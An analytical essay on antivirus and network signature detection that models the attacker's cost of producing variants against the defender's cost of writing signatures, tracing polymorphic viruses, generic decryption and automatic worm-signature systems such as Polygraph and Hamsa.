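# Signature detection and the cost of producing new variants

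## How the cost of a variant compares with the cost of a signature

Signature detection recognises threats that someone has met before. A defender studies a harmful item, stores a pattern from it and blocks later items that match. Antivirus programs, the best-known example, date from the late 1980s. According to Rutgers University's course notes on malware (malicious software), the first ones searched files for exact byte sequences from known viruses. Spam filters and keyword blocklists work in much the same way, as do some safeguards on AI systems.

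A defender can store a pattern for a threat only after someone has found it. If an attacker then alters the threat slightly, it may get past the pattern, and the defender has to write another. A common argument holds that signature detection works only while a new version of the threat costs the attacker more than a new pattern costs the defender, and that automation has reversed this ratio by making new versions nearly free. This argument combines several claims, which need to be separated before anyone can test them.

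### From hashes to rules

A signature is a pattern that a defender takes from known bad examples and compares with new items. The narrowest kind is a hash, a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a whole file. Changing one byte of the file changes the hash. *File hash signatures*, a page in the manual for the free antivirus engine ClamAV, describes this as the easiest signature to make. One command prints a line with the hash, the file's size and its name, and the scanner can use that line at once. The manual adds that a hash works only against malware whose file never changes.

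A byte string is broader because the defender searches for a stretch of code from inside the malicious file wherever it occurs. Carey Nachenberg, an engineer at the antivirus company Symantec, wrote in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (1997) that the sequence must be unique to the virus and present in every one of its infections. The string can also contain gaps. ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* provides wildcards that stand for any single byte or for any number of bytes.

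A rule, which joins several strings with logical conditions, is broader still. One example in ClamAV's manual matches a file when three short strings together occur more than five times, at least two of them are present, and the file also contains either the second string or a fourth. A rule can also describe behaviour. To detect an attacker setting up a scheduled task on a Windows machine, for example, a rule might look for the command that usually creates such tasks, or for the event that Windows logs when a task is created. *Definitions*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre at the non-profit MITRE, rates looking for the command as easier to evade, since the attacker may never use the command line.

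A variant is a changed copy that does the same job as the original but may not match its signature. Making one can be trivial. For example, the Rutgers notes give two machine instructions that both set a register to zero but have different bytes. Swapping one for the other doesn't change what the program does, but it breaks any signature that includes the replaced bytes. A signature's coverage is the number of variants it catches, which is typically one for a hash.

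High coverage depends on finding an invariant, a feature the attacker cannot change without breaking what the item does. Ransomware has to encrypt files, whatever its code looks like. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense uses the term "choke points" for behaviours that every way of carrying out an attack technique requires.

### Why a signature cannot be as broad as the defender likes

Broad patterns also match harmless items. A harmless item that a detector wrongly flags is a false positive, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged. Schultz, Eskin and colleagues explain in *Data Mining Methods for Detection of New Malicious Executables* that antivirus companies design signatures to keep this rate as close to zero as possible, and that signatures do badly on new malware as a result, because any method that generalises produces more false positives.

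*Automatic Generation of String Signatures for Malware Detection*, by Griffin, Schneider and colleagues, puts Symantec's ceiling for false positives at 0.1%. At that rate, a computer with a thousand programs would have one harmless program blocked, and Symantec had hundreds of millions of users. Hancock, the system the paper describes, automatically chooses 48-byte strings to use as signatures. Shorter strings would have matched more malware and more harmless software, and longer ones less of both. On malware from 2007 and 2008, Hancock's strictest settings caught 4.4% of the malicious files with no false positives. Its loosest settings caught 14.1%, but 7 of the 1,650 signatures matched harmless programs.

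Hancock also rejects a string if the malicious files that contain it look too unlike one another. Such a string could detect a great deal of malware, but unrelated programs mostly share code because their authors used the same library, and legitimate software uses those libraries too.

Behavioural rules have the same limit at a higher level. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, tell defenders to start from events that occur no matter how an attacker carries out a technique, and then to write exclusions for the harmless activity that also triggers them. Each exclusion has to rest on something the attacker can hardly modify, or the attacker can avoid detection by matching the exclusion.

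### A small model of the two costs

The model below is an illustration with made-up prices. Let V be the variant cost, what the attacker spends to produce one more working variant. Let U be the update cost, what the defender spends to write, test and distribute one more signature. Let m be the coverage. One signature deals with m variants, so the defender pays U/m per variant while the attacker pays V. The defender spends no more than the attacker when

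U/m ≤ V, or equivalently m ≥ U/V.

The quantity U/V is the break-even coverage, the number of variants one signature must catch for the defender to keep level.

If a variant costs the attacker V = $200, a signature costs the defender U = $400, and each signature covers m = 5 variants, the defender pays $80 per variant and the attacker pays $200. Break-even coverage is U/V = 2 variants per signature, so the defender is ahead even though a signature costs twice as much as a variant. If automation cuts V to $0.50 and nothing else changes, break-even coverage rises to 800.

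The defender's cost per variant is still $80, but the $200 that used to buy the attacker one variant now buys 400. At five variants per signature, the defender needs 80 signatures to cover them, which cost $32,000.

A signature takes time to reach users as well as money to produce. Suppose a new variant appears every T days and its signature reaches users L days after the variant's release (the update delay). If each signature catches only the variant it was made from, users are exposed to a variant without a signature for a fraction L/T of the time, up to a maximum of 1. With weekly variants and a one-day delay, that fraction is 1/7, or about 14%. With two variants a day and the same delay, some variant without a signature is always in circulation.

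Broader coverage also reduces exposure, provided the signature catches later variants in advance. If a signature works for m successive variants, a gap opens only once every m × T days, and the exposed share falls to L/(mT). With weekly variants, a one-day delay and m = 5, that is one day in 35, or about 3%. If variants come hourly, holding exposure at 14% requires either signatures that each cover 168 variants or a delay of under nine minutes. Cheaper signatures reduce the exposed share only if they are also faster to produce.

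Schultz and colleagues counted eight to ten new malicious programs a day, or one every two and a half to three hours. Scanners could not accurately detect most of them until a signature existed. By 2008 Symantec was receiving over a million distinct samples a year, about one every half minute, though many were variants of each other.

### What the ratio leaves out

The defender does not necessarily lose once U/m exceeds V, because the attacker's decision does not depend on U, the defender's spending. The attacker continues as long as a variant earns more than V before a signature blocks it. Suppose a live variant earns $300 a day. If V is $200, the attacker profits only when the signature takes more than 16 hours to arrive, so a defender who responds in 12 hours drives him out. If V is $0.50, the defender would have to respond in under two and a half minutes.

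According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft Research report, large-scale attacks must be profitable on average. In the report's example, knowing a dog's name would occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs costs far more than the information is worth. An attack whose other costs exceed its earnings loses money even if its variants cost nothing to produce.

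A defender with enough money can also keep paying for signatures that cost far more than the variants they detect. Suppose an attacker produces 10,000 variants a year at $0.50 each, and the defender writes 2,000 signatures at $400 each. The attacker spends $5,000 and the defender $800,000, a ratio of 160 to 1. Spread over ten million customers, the defender's cost is eight cents per customer per year, which a company can sustain for decades.

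A hospital or a bank worries more about the first variant of a family than about later ones. The first gets through even when signature coverage is excellent, and if it does enough damage, the cost of the next thousand hardly matters. The cost model in *Beyond the Hype* (2020), an evaluation of commercial malware detectors, splits malware into easy files, which can each do at most $2,000 of damage, and hard ones, such as previously unknown malware and the tailored tools of skilled intruders. It assumes that an attack does half its damage in 15 minutes. The signature-based detector was cheapest when hard files were rare or did little harm. As hard files became more common or more harmful, a faster machine-learning tool became cheapest, and then the tools that caught the most hard files. The choice therefore depends on how much hard malware a buyer expects, which buyers rarely know, and the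 paper suggests pairing signature-based and machine-learning tools.

A low V usually depends on automation that someone has already paid for. If F is the fixed cost of that automation and v the running cost per variant, then n variants cost F/n + v each. With F = $20,000 and v = $0.50, an attacker who makes 100 variants pays about $200 for each, the same as by hand, and the defender's break-even coverage is still 2. An attacker who makes 40,000 pays $1 for each, which raises the break-even coverage to 400. The defender therefore faces the unfavourable ratio when attackers produce variants in bulk or borrow tools from someone who does.

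A defender therefore does best to target F, the attacker's up-front work. Nachenberg estimated that it takes weeks or even months to build a mutation engine, a program that rewrites a virus's visible code at each infection. A signature that matches an invariant in the engine's output wastes all of that work.

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) models the attacker's costs and tests the model on records of two million attack signatures from Symantec. The attacker pays a large sum to develop an exploit, the code that takes advantage of a particular software flaw, and almost nothing to maintain it. Repacking, which wraps the program in a new compressed or encrypted shell so that its bytes change, takes minutes and needs no human. The optimal policy is to pay for a new exploit only when the shrinking pool of unpatched machines no longer yields enough. The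 records supported this: mass attackers tended to use one flaw per software version, prefer simple flaws, and adopt new ones slowly. In this model, a new variant costs the attacker very little if the defender's signature matches only the shell, and a lot if it matches the exploit inside.

### Three claims that travel together

The argument that automation reversed the ratio holds only if U/V rose above m. People who make it usually cite only the low cost of variants, but it also depends on updates staying expensive and coverage staying low. If U had fallen as fast as V, U/V would not have changed, and if m had risen enough, U/V could have risen without exceeding m.

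The first claim is strongest for the outer shell of a program, as the repacking figures suggest, and much weaker for new exploits. Judging whether language models have changed this for exploits requires looking at the measured prices of using the models.

The second claim is true of some signatures and false of others. Griffin and colleagues found that Symantec's engineers wrote signatures by hand, short of time, and checked each batch with a scan of harmless software that took several hours. Nearly a decade later, *Security* (2018), a paper on the false positives and slowdowns that signatures cause, still described the work as largely manual, with additional testing. A hash, by contrast, takes one command to produce. If the whole update cost $0.10 and a variant $0.50, break-even coverage would be 0.2, so even a signature that catches a single file would cost less than the variant it catches.

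Defenders can't rely on hashing every malicious file, because someone first has to obtain each file and every customer has to receive its hash. Symantec's signature set already ran to tens of megabytes, and the company was sending updates to hundreds of millions of machines several dozen times a day. Generating broader signatures automatically also costs customers money, through false positives. *Security* reports an estimate that false positives cost the average company $1.27 million a year, including the cost of reaching real alarms too late, and expects automatic generation to make false positives worse.

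The third claim is the least settled because measured coverage varies by a factor of several hundred thousand. The table gives the cost of three cases, using the model's figure of $400 per signature.

| Signatures | Malicious files per signature | Cost per file at U = $400 |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | 1 | $400 |
| Hancock's strictest run (Griffin and colleagues) | about 6 (206 signatures, 1,194 files) | $69 |
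| Best three at VirusBuster (Papp) | about 300,000 | about a tenth of a cent |

The last row comes from *‘Signatures are dead.’ ‘Really?’* (Papp, 2010), by a developer at the Hungarian antivirus company VirusBuster. Three of the company's signatures detected nearly a million samples in its collection. On average, each covered hundreds of times the 800 needed to break even in the cheap-variant case, so some signatures remain worthwhile even when variants are cheap. However, these were the company's three best signatures, and Papp acknowledged that signatures missed hundreds of thousands of malicious files every day.

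Counting files can also make a signature look more effective than it is, because a million repacked copies of one program may all be the same attack. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes instead counting the distinct ways of carrying out a technique. A set of rules that detects two of eight known ways scores 2/8, however many copies it has stopped. An attacker can evade those rules by using any of the other six.

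Coverage also depends on whether the attacker tests against the detector before attacking. *Challenging conventional wisdom on AV signatures (Part 1 of 2)* (zynamics, 2010) blames the failure of signatures on this testing rather than on price. An attacker writes a backdoor, runs it against the antivirus products on sale, adjusts it until none of them reacts, and only then attacks. When the victim finds the backdoor, the antivirus company writes a signature and ships it to everyone, including the attacker, who starts again. Any detector that the attacker can own and test against would do as badly, whether or not it uses byte patterns. In the terms of the model, a signature that would catch 10,000 possible variants has a coverage of one against an attacker who discards those 10,000 before releasing anything.

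*Challenging conventional wisdom on AV signatures (Part 2 of 2)* (zynamics, 2010) proposed keeping signatures secret and giving each bank different ones, so that a leak would expose only the bank that leaked. The company's software could usually generate dozens or even hundreds of signatures for the same group of related malware, each matching every member on a different piece of code. A reader commented that the banks would still share one method of unpacking files before the scan, so an attacker who defeated the unpacking would not have to evade the signatures at all.

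## Virus scanners and mutation engines, 1986 to 1997

A computer virus is a program that attaches copies of itself to other programs or to the start-up area of a disk. Alan Solomon, who ran S&S International, a British company that made an early antivirus toolkit, starts *A Brief History of PC Viruses* in 1986 with Brain. Brain copied itself onto floppy disks, changed their labels and did nothing else. The first viruses to infect program files also spread exact copies of themselves, so an analyst could use a byte string from one copy to detect all the others. In the cost model, ten thousand machines infected with the same virus still counted as one variant, and the virus's author had to change the program by hand to get another.

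Solomon put the number of first-class antivirus analysts in the world at 10 to 15 in 1993. Analysts had to disassemble viruses, which means turning machine code back into readable instructions. A newcomer took a week to disassemble Jerusalem, a simple virus that deleted programs on any Friday the 13th, while someone who had done a few hundred viruses could do it in 15 minutes.

Hand-made variants became common after 1990, when a bulletin board in Bulgaria (a computer that others dialled into) began giving full access to its virus collection to anyone who uploaded a new virus. Boards in several other countries copied the idea. The easiest way to gain access was to download some source code, change it slightly and upload the result. Solomon counted 200 to 300 viruses in December 1990 and 1,000 a year later. An analyst who needs a day for each virus can analyse about 250 a year.

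Defenders responded by making each signature match more variants. Virus Bulletin (1992), a British trade magazine that printed search patterns for its readers, gave the example of three related viruses called Parasite, whose patterns differed in only a few bytes. Replacing those bytes with wildcards produced one pattern that matched all three and would probably match the next variant too. The magazine advised against using wildcards for two viruses called RNA, which were written with an ordinary compiler, because a looser pattern might also match harmless programs from that compiler.

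More signatures also made scanners slower. The earliest scanners searched every byte of every program, which took a long time on a 4.77 megahertz PC. Most viruses were under 4 kilobytes long and sat at the beginning or end of the file, so developers found that reading less than 8 kilobytes per program caught the great majority. Nachenberg describes a further shortcut, entry-point scanning. The entry point is where the first instruction runs when a program starts. Almost every file virus either sat there or put an instruction there that jumped to the virus. The scanner starts at the entry point, follows any jumps until it reaches an instruction that does not jump, and compares only the bytes there with its signatures.

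The shortcut made each scan faster, but it worked only while virus authors kept putting their code in predictable positions. In 1992 a Bulgarian who called himself Dark Avenger released Commander Bomber, a virus whose position in the file was unpredictable. Scanners then had to search whole files again or find a better way to locate the virus.

### Encrypted viruses

Cascade, which a German programmer wrote in 1987, kept most of its code encrypted. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body that does the harm and a short decryption routine that runs first, unscrambles the body in memory and passes control to it. When the virus infects another file, it scrambles the body again, usually with a different key. Nachenberg illustrates this by shifting letters, so that VIRUS becomes WJSVT in one infection and XKTWU in the next.

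Scanners could not detect an encrypted virus by a string from its body, but the decryption routine had to stay readable so that the processor could run it. In most encrypted viruses, this routine was also identical in every infection. Nachenberg says that most of these routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinct bytes, which was often enough for an analyst to name the virus on sight. Scanners could therefore use the same method as before, with a string from the decryption routine instead of the body.

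Such short strings are more likely to cause false positives and to turn up in a different virus. Misidentifying a virus mattered because many antivirus products also repaired infected files, and a repair meant for the wrong virus could ruin the program. According to Virus Bulletin, the only stable pattern in all copies of Flip, another virus of the period, was a 16-byte stretch of the decryption routine, and half of the bytes in the published pattern are wildcards. Many scanners used this pattern. Central Point's antivirus program stored it unencrypted in its own files, so five rival products reported that Central Point's software had the Flip virus.

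Developers reduced these errors with a second check they called x-raying. When a scanner found a suspicious decryption routine, it tried a few simple decryption methods on the bytes that followed and looked for a known virus body in the result. This usually worked because most virus writers used simple encryption. In 1997 Nachenberg wrote that encrypted viruses posed few problems.

### A new decryption routine for every infection

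In 1990 Mark Washburn, starting from a virus whose code had appeared in a book, wrote the first virus whose decryption routine also changed. Researchers came to call such viruses polymorphic. Solomon reports that the longest string common to all copies of Washburn's early versions was two bytes, and that a later version, V2P6, reduced this to one. Strings that short occur by chance in almost any program.

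A virus that changed its own code at random would mostly produce copies that crashed. Polymorphic viruses instead carry a mutation engine, which writes new decryption routines that are sure to work. An infection goes as follows:

1. The user starts an infected program, and the decryption routine unscrambles the virus body in memory.
2. The virus selects another program to infect, and the engine writes a fresh decryption routine for it. The new routine does the same job as the old one but may use entirely different instructions, including some that do nothing.
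3. The engine also writes the matching encryption routine and uses it to scramble a copy of the unchanged body.
4. The virus attaches the new decryption routine and the scrambled body to the program.

Two files infected with the same virus may have no byte string in common that a scanner could use. Nachenberg says that the more complex mutation engines could produce billions of billions of billions of different decryption routines. Each infection is a new variant that takes the virus's author no extra work, and a byte string taken from one infection detects only that one.

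### Detectors written by hand

To detect a polymorphic virus, a defender had to write a program instead of copying out a string. An analyst studied the engine, worked out what its decryption routines had in common, and wrote code that checked whether that engine could have produced the instructions at a file's entry point. Nachenberg describes this as thorough analysis followed by significant programming by a trained researcher. The resulting detectors often slowed the whole product. They were also prone to false positives, because the better engines generated routines that looked much like legitimate code.

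Some companies could not develop detection for polymorphic viruses. Solomon says many vendors copied their search strings from Virus Bulletin, IBM's scanner or competitors' products. Polymorphic viruses had no fixed string to copy, and many products still missed Washburn's viruses two years after they appeared.

Washburn's polymorphic viruses did limited damage because they hardly spread. Tequila, a Swiss polymorphic virus, began spreading widely in April 1991 after a friend of its author stole a copy and planted it on the master disks of his father, a software distributor. A few scanners could detect it by May, but not all the major ones did so reliably until September. Users of the slowest major products therefore waited about five months for reliable detection.

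To be reliable, a scanner had to detect every copy of a virus. Suppose it misses a share q of infected files, the user restores the files it flags, and the virus then infects those again. The missed files stay infected, and each reinfected file again has probability q of being missed, so after k rounds the undetected share is 1 − (1 − q)^k. If q is 10%, about 65% of the files carry infections that the scanner cannot detect after ten rounds. If q is 1%, the share takes 69 rounds to reach half. Solomon describes users who watched the scanner report fewer and fewer infections and concluded that they had won, when the remaining infected files were the ones it missed.

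*Hunting for Metamorphic*, a later paper on virus detection, cites tests by Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some files infected by viruses using Dark Avenger's engine, occasionally as many as 10%. In June 1992, Virus Bulletin tested 17 scanners on 150 files infected with six other polymorphic viruses. Eight scanners found all 150, IBM's found 20 despite a perfect score on the viruses then in circulation, and two found none. One of those two came from XTree, which had not supplied an updated version and left the antivirus business early in 1993.

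The eight perfect scores show that companies willing to pay for hand-written detection could achieve it. Virus Bulletin's editorial in the same issue estimated that maintaining a scanner took hundreds of man-hours a month, and that the number was rising. It predicted that the cost would drive many companies out of the market within three years.

### Engines and kits that others could reuse

Building a mutation engine took skill and time, but an author could give the finished engine away. Dark Avenger did so in January 1992. His Mutation Engine was a module that came with the source code of a simple virus and instructions for joining the two, so someone who could write only a basic virus could now make it polymorphic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bulgarian 'Dark Avenger' Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reports that he posted the engine on several bulletin boards and listed a Bulgarian telephone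 number for technical support.

Few viruses used the engine, though defenders had expected many. Solomon counts a dozen or two, and an unsigned note accompanying Yetiser's *Mutation Engine Report* (1992) puts the number at 33. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* reported that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, found he could detect the engine itself and ignore the virus attached to it. A scanner that caught one of these viruses therefore caught nearly all of them, and Solomon thinks virus authors stayed away once they realised this. The better laboratories first shipped a detector that found 90 to 99% of infected files, then one that found them all. McAfee Associates, one of the larger vendors, dated its detector to March, about two months after the engine appeared, in the press release *Dark Avenger Mutation Engine No Threat to Protected PCs* (1992).

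Authors who borrowed the engine saved the weeks of work needed to write one, but defenders could use a single existing detector against all of their viruses. An author who wanted to evade detection had to build a new engine or alter an old one, and in 1993 several did. The Dutch group Trident released an engine that Solomon considered much harder to detect reliably than Dark Avenger's, and very difficult to detect without false alarms. Others released their own engines, and Trident's went through several versions. Each engine or version that differed enough from earlier ones required another detector.

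The first serious kits for writing whole viruses, the Virus Creation Laboratory and the Phalcon/Skism Mass-Produced Code Generator, appeared in August 1992. They let anyone who could use a computer make a virus. By Solomon's count, people used them to make dozens of viruses within twelve months, while the total number of known viruses rose from about 1,500 to about 3,000. The kits therefore accounted for perhaps a few percent of the growth, and most new viruses still came from people who wrote or edited code.

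Forecasters took the growth in virus numbers as proof that scanning had no future. Jim Bates, writing in Virus Bulletin in 1992, assumed 1,000 viruses doubling every six months and projected more than a million by June 1997. His assumptions implied nearly half a million by November 1996, but Nachenberg gives the number for that month as more than 10,000. The volume that defenders faced depended on how easy variants were to produce and how many people were producing them. Engines and kits had made variants very easy to produce, but not many people were making them.

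### Letting the virus decrypt itself

*The Evolution of Polymorphic Viruses* divides detection methods into those that recognise the decryption routine and those that look for the virus body it decrypts. Hand-written detectors mostly did the former, so they targeted the part of the virus that the mutation engine was built to vary. All the polymorphic viruses that Nachenberg knew of in 1997 copied the body exactly from one infection to the next and only encrypted it differently. Because the body had to be decrypted before it could run, each running infection produced the same decrypted code.

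In the mid-1990s, several antivirus companies adopted generic decryption, which lets an encrypted virus decrypt itself so that the scanner can search its body. The scanner contains an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor and memory so that software can run in it without affecting the real machine. The scanner loads a file into the emulator and runs it from its entry point. If the file is infected, the virus's decryption routine runs first and unscrambles the body in the emulated memory. At regular intervals, the scanner searches the changed parts of memory for ordinary byte strings and stops when one matches.

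The complexity of the encryption hardly matters, because the virus decrypts itself. The analyst needs only a string from the body, as with any virus from 1988. The method also identifies the exact strain, and it produces fewer false positives than the hand-written detectors because it compares fixed code with fixed code. Nachenberg says the method let a researcher add a new polymorphic virus to a scanner in minutes or hours instead of days or months.

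*Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (Nachenberg, 1996) introduced Striker, Symantec's version of the technique, and named Norton AntiVirus 2.0 for Windows 95 as the first Symantec product to have it. Nachenberg worked for Symantec, which was selling the technique, and he gives ranges and no measurements, so the amount of work it saved is a vendor's estimate. It is easy to believe that it did save work, because an analyst no longer had to understand the mutation engine at all.

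He also says that many companies had been unable to spare engineers for polymorphic viruses, which were a small minority of all viruses. With generic decryption, they could detect most of these viruses with little more effort than an ordinary virus took.

### How long to run a clean file

A scanner can stop emulating an infected file once a signature matches. Nearly all files are clean and produce no match, so the scanner needs a rule for when to give up, which Nachenberg calls perhaps the hardest part of the design. Emulating each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but scanning a disk with 1,000 programs would take three and a half days. Stopping after 15 instructions would be fast but would miss any virus whose decryption routine began with enough instructions that do nothing.

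A scanner has to judge whether a program that has done nothing suspicious so far might still decrypt a virus later. Nachenberg compares this to determining whether a program will ever finish, which Alan Turing proved no program can always do. In 1997 antivirus researchers had not agreed on how a scanner should decide, and each product had its own rule.

The simple model counts the company's work on each signature, which is done once, but leaves out emulation time, which every user spends on every clean file at every scan. A virus author can lengthen emulation by adding idle instructions, which take little skill to write. The company can respond only by raising the emulation limit, which slows the product for all its customers, or by accepting some misses.

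A virus could also exploit differences between processors. Nachenberg imagined a decryption routine that used instructions peculiar to the 80286, an older chip. An emulator that imitated the newer 80486 might fail to decrypt the virus, which would still work on the older machines in use. Imitating every type of processor would mean emulating each file about 20 times, which would make the scanner unusable. The company could write detectors by hand, but only for a few such viruses. He thought these viruses might be no harder to write than existing ones.

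### IBM's automatic signatures

Generic decryption turned a polymorphic virus back into an ordinary one, but ordinary viruses still took up analysts' time. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994), Jeffrey Kephart wrote that analyzing a new virus took several hours, sometimes days, and that two or three new ones appeared every day. He and Bill Arnold built a system at IBM that chose signatures automatically.

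The system first ran a suspected virus on an isolated machine among decoy programs that existed only to be infected. It then compared the infected decoys to find the bytes that stayed the same from copy to copy. From these it kept only code, because virus writers can easily change data. Every 16- or 24-byte sequence in the remaining code was a candidate signature.

The system then estimated how likely each candidate was to occur in legitimate software. Searching all the world's programs was impossible, so it counted how often short sequences of up to five or eight bytes occurred in half a gigabyte of ordinary programs and combined the counts into a probability for the longer string. It tested the candidate with the lowest probability against the same collection before making it the signature. Kephart's patent, *Methods and apparatus for evaluating and extracting signatures of computer viruses*,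 also allows a signature to match with a few bytes wrong, which can catch slightly altered variants but produces more false positives.

By 1994 the extractor had produced signatures for about 1,500 viruses over three years. Kephart wrote that one expert working half-time kept IBM up to date, while some competitors employed a dozen analysts or more. That is a labour ratio of at least 24 to 1, although it compares IBM's own account of its staffing with an estimate of its rivals'. Kephart also judged that the extractor picked better strings than typical human experts, based on the relatively few false positives from IBM's scanner.

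Symantec bought IBM's technology in the mid-1990s and found that it led to many false positives, according to Griffin and colleagues, whose Hancock system later tried to solve the same problem. Symantec's engineers thought the technology had worked better for IBM because IBM sold mainly to corporations, whose programs it could collect and test against. Symantec's home users ran a far wider range of programs, which no collection could represent.

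Kephart found that the probability estimates were good for ranking candidate strings but poor in absolute terms, a weakness that would have mattered more at Symantec. A ranking can identify the best string in a virus, but it cannot show that the string is safe. Griffin and colleagues report that the IBM researchers could set a threshold that let no bad signature through, but 48% of the signatures it rejected would have been harmless. Automation had made signatures easy to write, but the work of checking whether they were safe still depended on how much harmless software the company had to protect.

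Scanner updates typically went out monthly, according to Kephart, and many customers used software more than a year out of date. For them, cutting the analyst's work from a week to an hour barely shortened the delay in getting updates. Such delays were tolerable while viruses spread on floppy disks, but the Internet worm of 1988 reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of machines in less than a day.

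### The engine's price against the signature's

The mutation engine reversed the balance of effort for byte strings. An attacker could now produce a new variant with almost no work, while each string still took an analyst's time and covered one infection. Hand-written detectors covered everything an engine could produce, but they took days or months to write, roughly as long as an engine took to build. Generic decryption kept that coverage and removed most of the work. If an engine takes its author 160 hours, a detector that also takes 160 hours leaves the two sides level, while a four-hour signature for the virus body takes the defender one hour for every 40 of the author's.

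The defender's advantage is smaller against someone who borrows an engine. If joining the engine to a new virus takes four hours and producing the signature takes four hours, both sides spend the same time, about as they did with ordinary viruses. Generic decryption removed the extra protection that the engine had given, but the defender still had to find a string for each new virus.

Matching a fixed string after decryption depended on a virus body that stayed the same in every copy. Virus writers then began to change the body too. Beaucamps, in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*, describes viruses that thoroughly rewrite their own code at each infection, so the copies differ even after decryption. An emulator can run such a virus to the end without uncovering a fixed string to match.

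## Automatic signature generation and its proved limits, 2003 to 2008

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network, usually by exploiting a flaw in software that accepts outside connections. According to *Hamsa* (Li, Sanghi and colleagues, 2006), a worm could infect every vulnerable machine in a few hours or even minutes. Analysts usually had a signature ready hours or days after a new worm appeared, according to *Polygraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2005). A worm could therefore finish spreading before even a fast analyst had a signature ready. From 2003, researchers built systems that wrote signatures without an analyst.

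These signatures were meant for intrusion detection systems, which search the traffic entering an organisation's network for known patterns. When a pattern matches, the system can raise an alarm or cut the connection.

### One string for each worm

Honeycomb (2003), Autograph (2004) and EarlyBird (2004) searched suspicious traffic for recurring byte patterns and made each signature from one unbroken string. Honeycomb collected its traffic from a honeypot, a machine with no legitimate users, so any connection to it is suspect. Autograph collected traffic from computers that were scanning the network for targets. IBM's extractor had compared infected decoy programs in much the same way ten years earlier.

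To avoid false positives, these systems needed a long string that every copy of the worm contained. The worms of the time had such a string because they sent nearly the same bytes to every victim. Newsome and colleagues attributed this to luck. Virus authors had been varying their code for years, and free software made it easy to do the same for a worm. Generic decryption handled such variation in files, but a network gateway has to check every connection at the speed of the link.

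### What an exploit cannot leave out

Polygraph is based on a difference between viruses and worms. A virus runs because a user starts the infected program, so its author can rewrite every byte as long as the result still works. A worm must first exploit a flaw in a particular piece of software, and that flaw determines part of what the worm sends.

Many worms of the period exploited buffer overflows, which occur when a program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input and fails to check the input's length. The attacker sends too much, and the excess overwrites the return address, which determines where the program continues. The new address leads to the attacker's own code.

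Such an attack can vary most of its bytes by encrypting the code it delivers and filling the spare space with anything. But the request must follow the path through the program that leads to the flaw, which often requires certain keywords, and the new return address must point somewhere useful. For Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server, the request had to begin with "GET", ask for an ".ida" file and contain the address of a suitable instruction in a common Windows library. Only six such addresses worked on both of the Windows 2000 versions the researchers considered. They studied more than fifteen flaws and found nearly all required some fixed bytes.

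Each of these fragments is too short or too common to serve as a signature alone, so Polygraph combined them and called each one a token. It extracted every string of at least two bytes that recurred in the suspicious traffic and built one of three kinds of signature. A conjunction signature requires all the tokens in any order, while a subsequence signature requires them in a fixed order. A Bayes signature scores each token by how much more often it appears in worms than in ordinary traffic, and flags a connection whose total score passes a threshold.

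Newsome and colleagues tested this on worms they made from real exploits, filling every position that could vary with random bytes. The table gives the share of ordinary traffic that each signature wrongly matched for two of the exploits, one against the Apache web server and one against BIND, which translates internet names into addresses. None of the signatures missed a copy of the worm.

| Signature | Apache exploit | BIND exploit |
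|---|---|---|
| Longest common string | 92.5% | 0.33% |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Bayes | 0.008% | 0.0023% |
| Conjunction | 0.0024% | 0% |
| Subsequence | 0.0008% | 0% |

The longest string in the Apache worm was a standard part of almost every web request. The subsequence signature matched about one of the 125,301 requests in a ten-day record.

Polygraph needed three copies of the worm to generate a working signature. With only two, the signature included strings that those copies shared by chance, and it missed every other copy. Polygraph generated a signature from 100 copies in under ten seconds. One signature matched everything the mutation engine could produce, and an update took a few seconds of computing.

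That result assumed a clean collection of worm traffic. If ordinary traffic got mixed in, Polygraph grouped similar samples and wrote a signature for each group. This also worked, but the running time grew with the square of the number of samples, and 25 samples took up to ten minutes.

### Faster learning with a guarantee

Hamsa was built to be faster and harder to fool. Li and colleagues proved that finding the best set of tokens in a mixed collection is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Hamsa instead adds one token at a time. Each time, it considers only tokens that keep the signature's matches in normal traffic below a limit, and picks the one that covers the most suspicious traffic. The limit gets stricter as the signature grows.

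This procedure bounds the share of worms that the signature can miss. If a share α of the collected suspicious traffic is worm traffic, and the limits for the successive steps add up to σ, the signature misses at most σ(1 − α)/α of the worm copies. With limits of 20%, 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, σ is 0.35, so the signature misses at most 1.84% of the worms if 5% of the collection is ordinary traffic, and at most 8.75% if 20% is. The bound holds only if the exploit's necessary tokens are rare enough in normal traffic to meet the limits. It also assumes that the attacker does not choose which samples enter the collection.

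No polymorphic worms were known on the internet, so these tests also used artificial ones. Hamsa's signatures caught all 5,000 test copies of each of five worms. For three worms, they matched none of the 16 gigabytes of normal traffic. For the other two, made with the mutation engines CLET and TAPiON, they matched 0.06% and 0.18%. At the higher rate, a site with a million legitimate connections would lose about 1,800 of them.

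Hamsa ran 64 to 361 times faster than Polygraph when Li and colleagues wrote both systems in the same programming language. They also added 40 tokens to each worm copy, taken from the ordinary traffic in the same collection. Polygraph's signature then missed every worm, while Hamsa's was still correct.

Ten samples were enough for Hamsa when a worm used random filler, but it needed more for worms generated with CLET and TAPiON, which padded their output with pieces of English words. In one case, 95% of the copies contained the letters "ER". Every copy in a small sample could contain "ER" by chance, and a signature that required those letters missed 5% of later copies. Li and colleagues recommended about 100 samples for an unknown worm.

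### Decoys

The padding caused the "ER" error by accident, but an attacker can cause the same error deliberately. In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song described such attacks on their own earlier system. Every training example is a real worm with the correct label, but the attacker adds strings that the exploit does not need, and the learner, the program that derives the signature, wrongly treats them as necessary.

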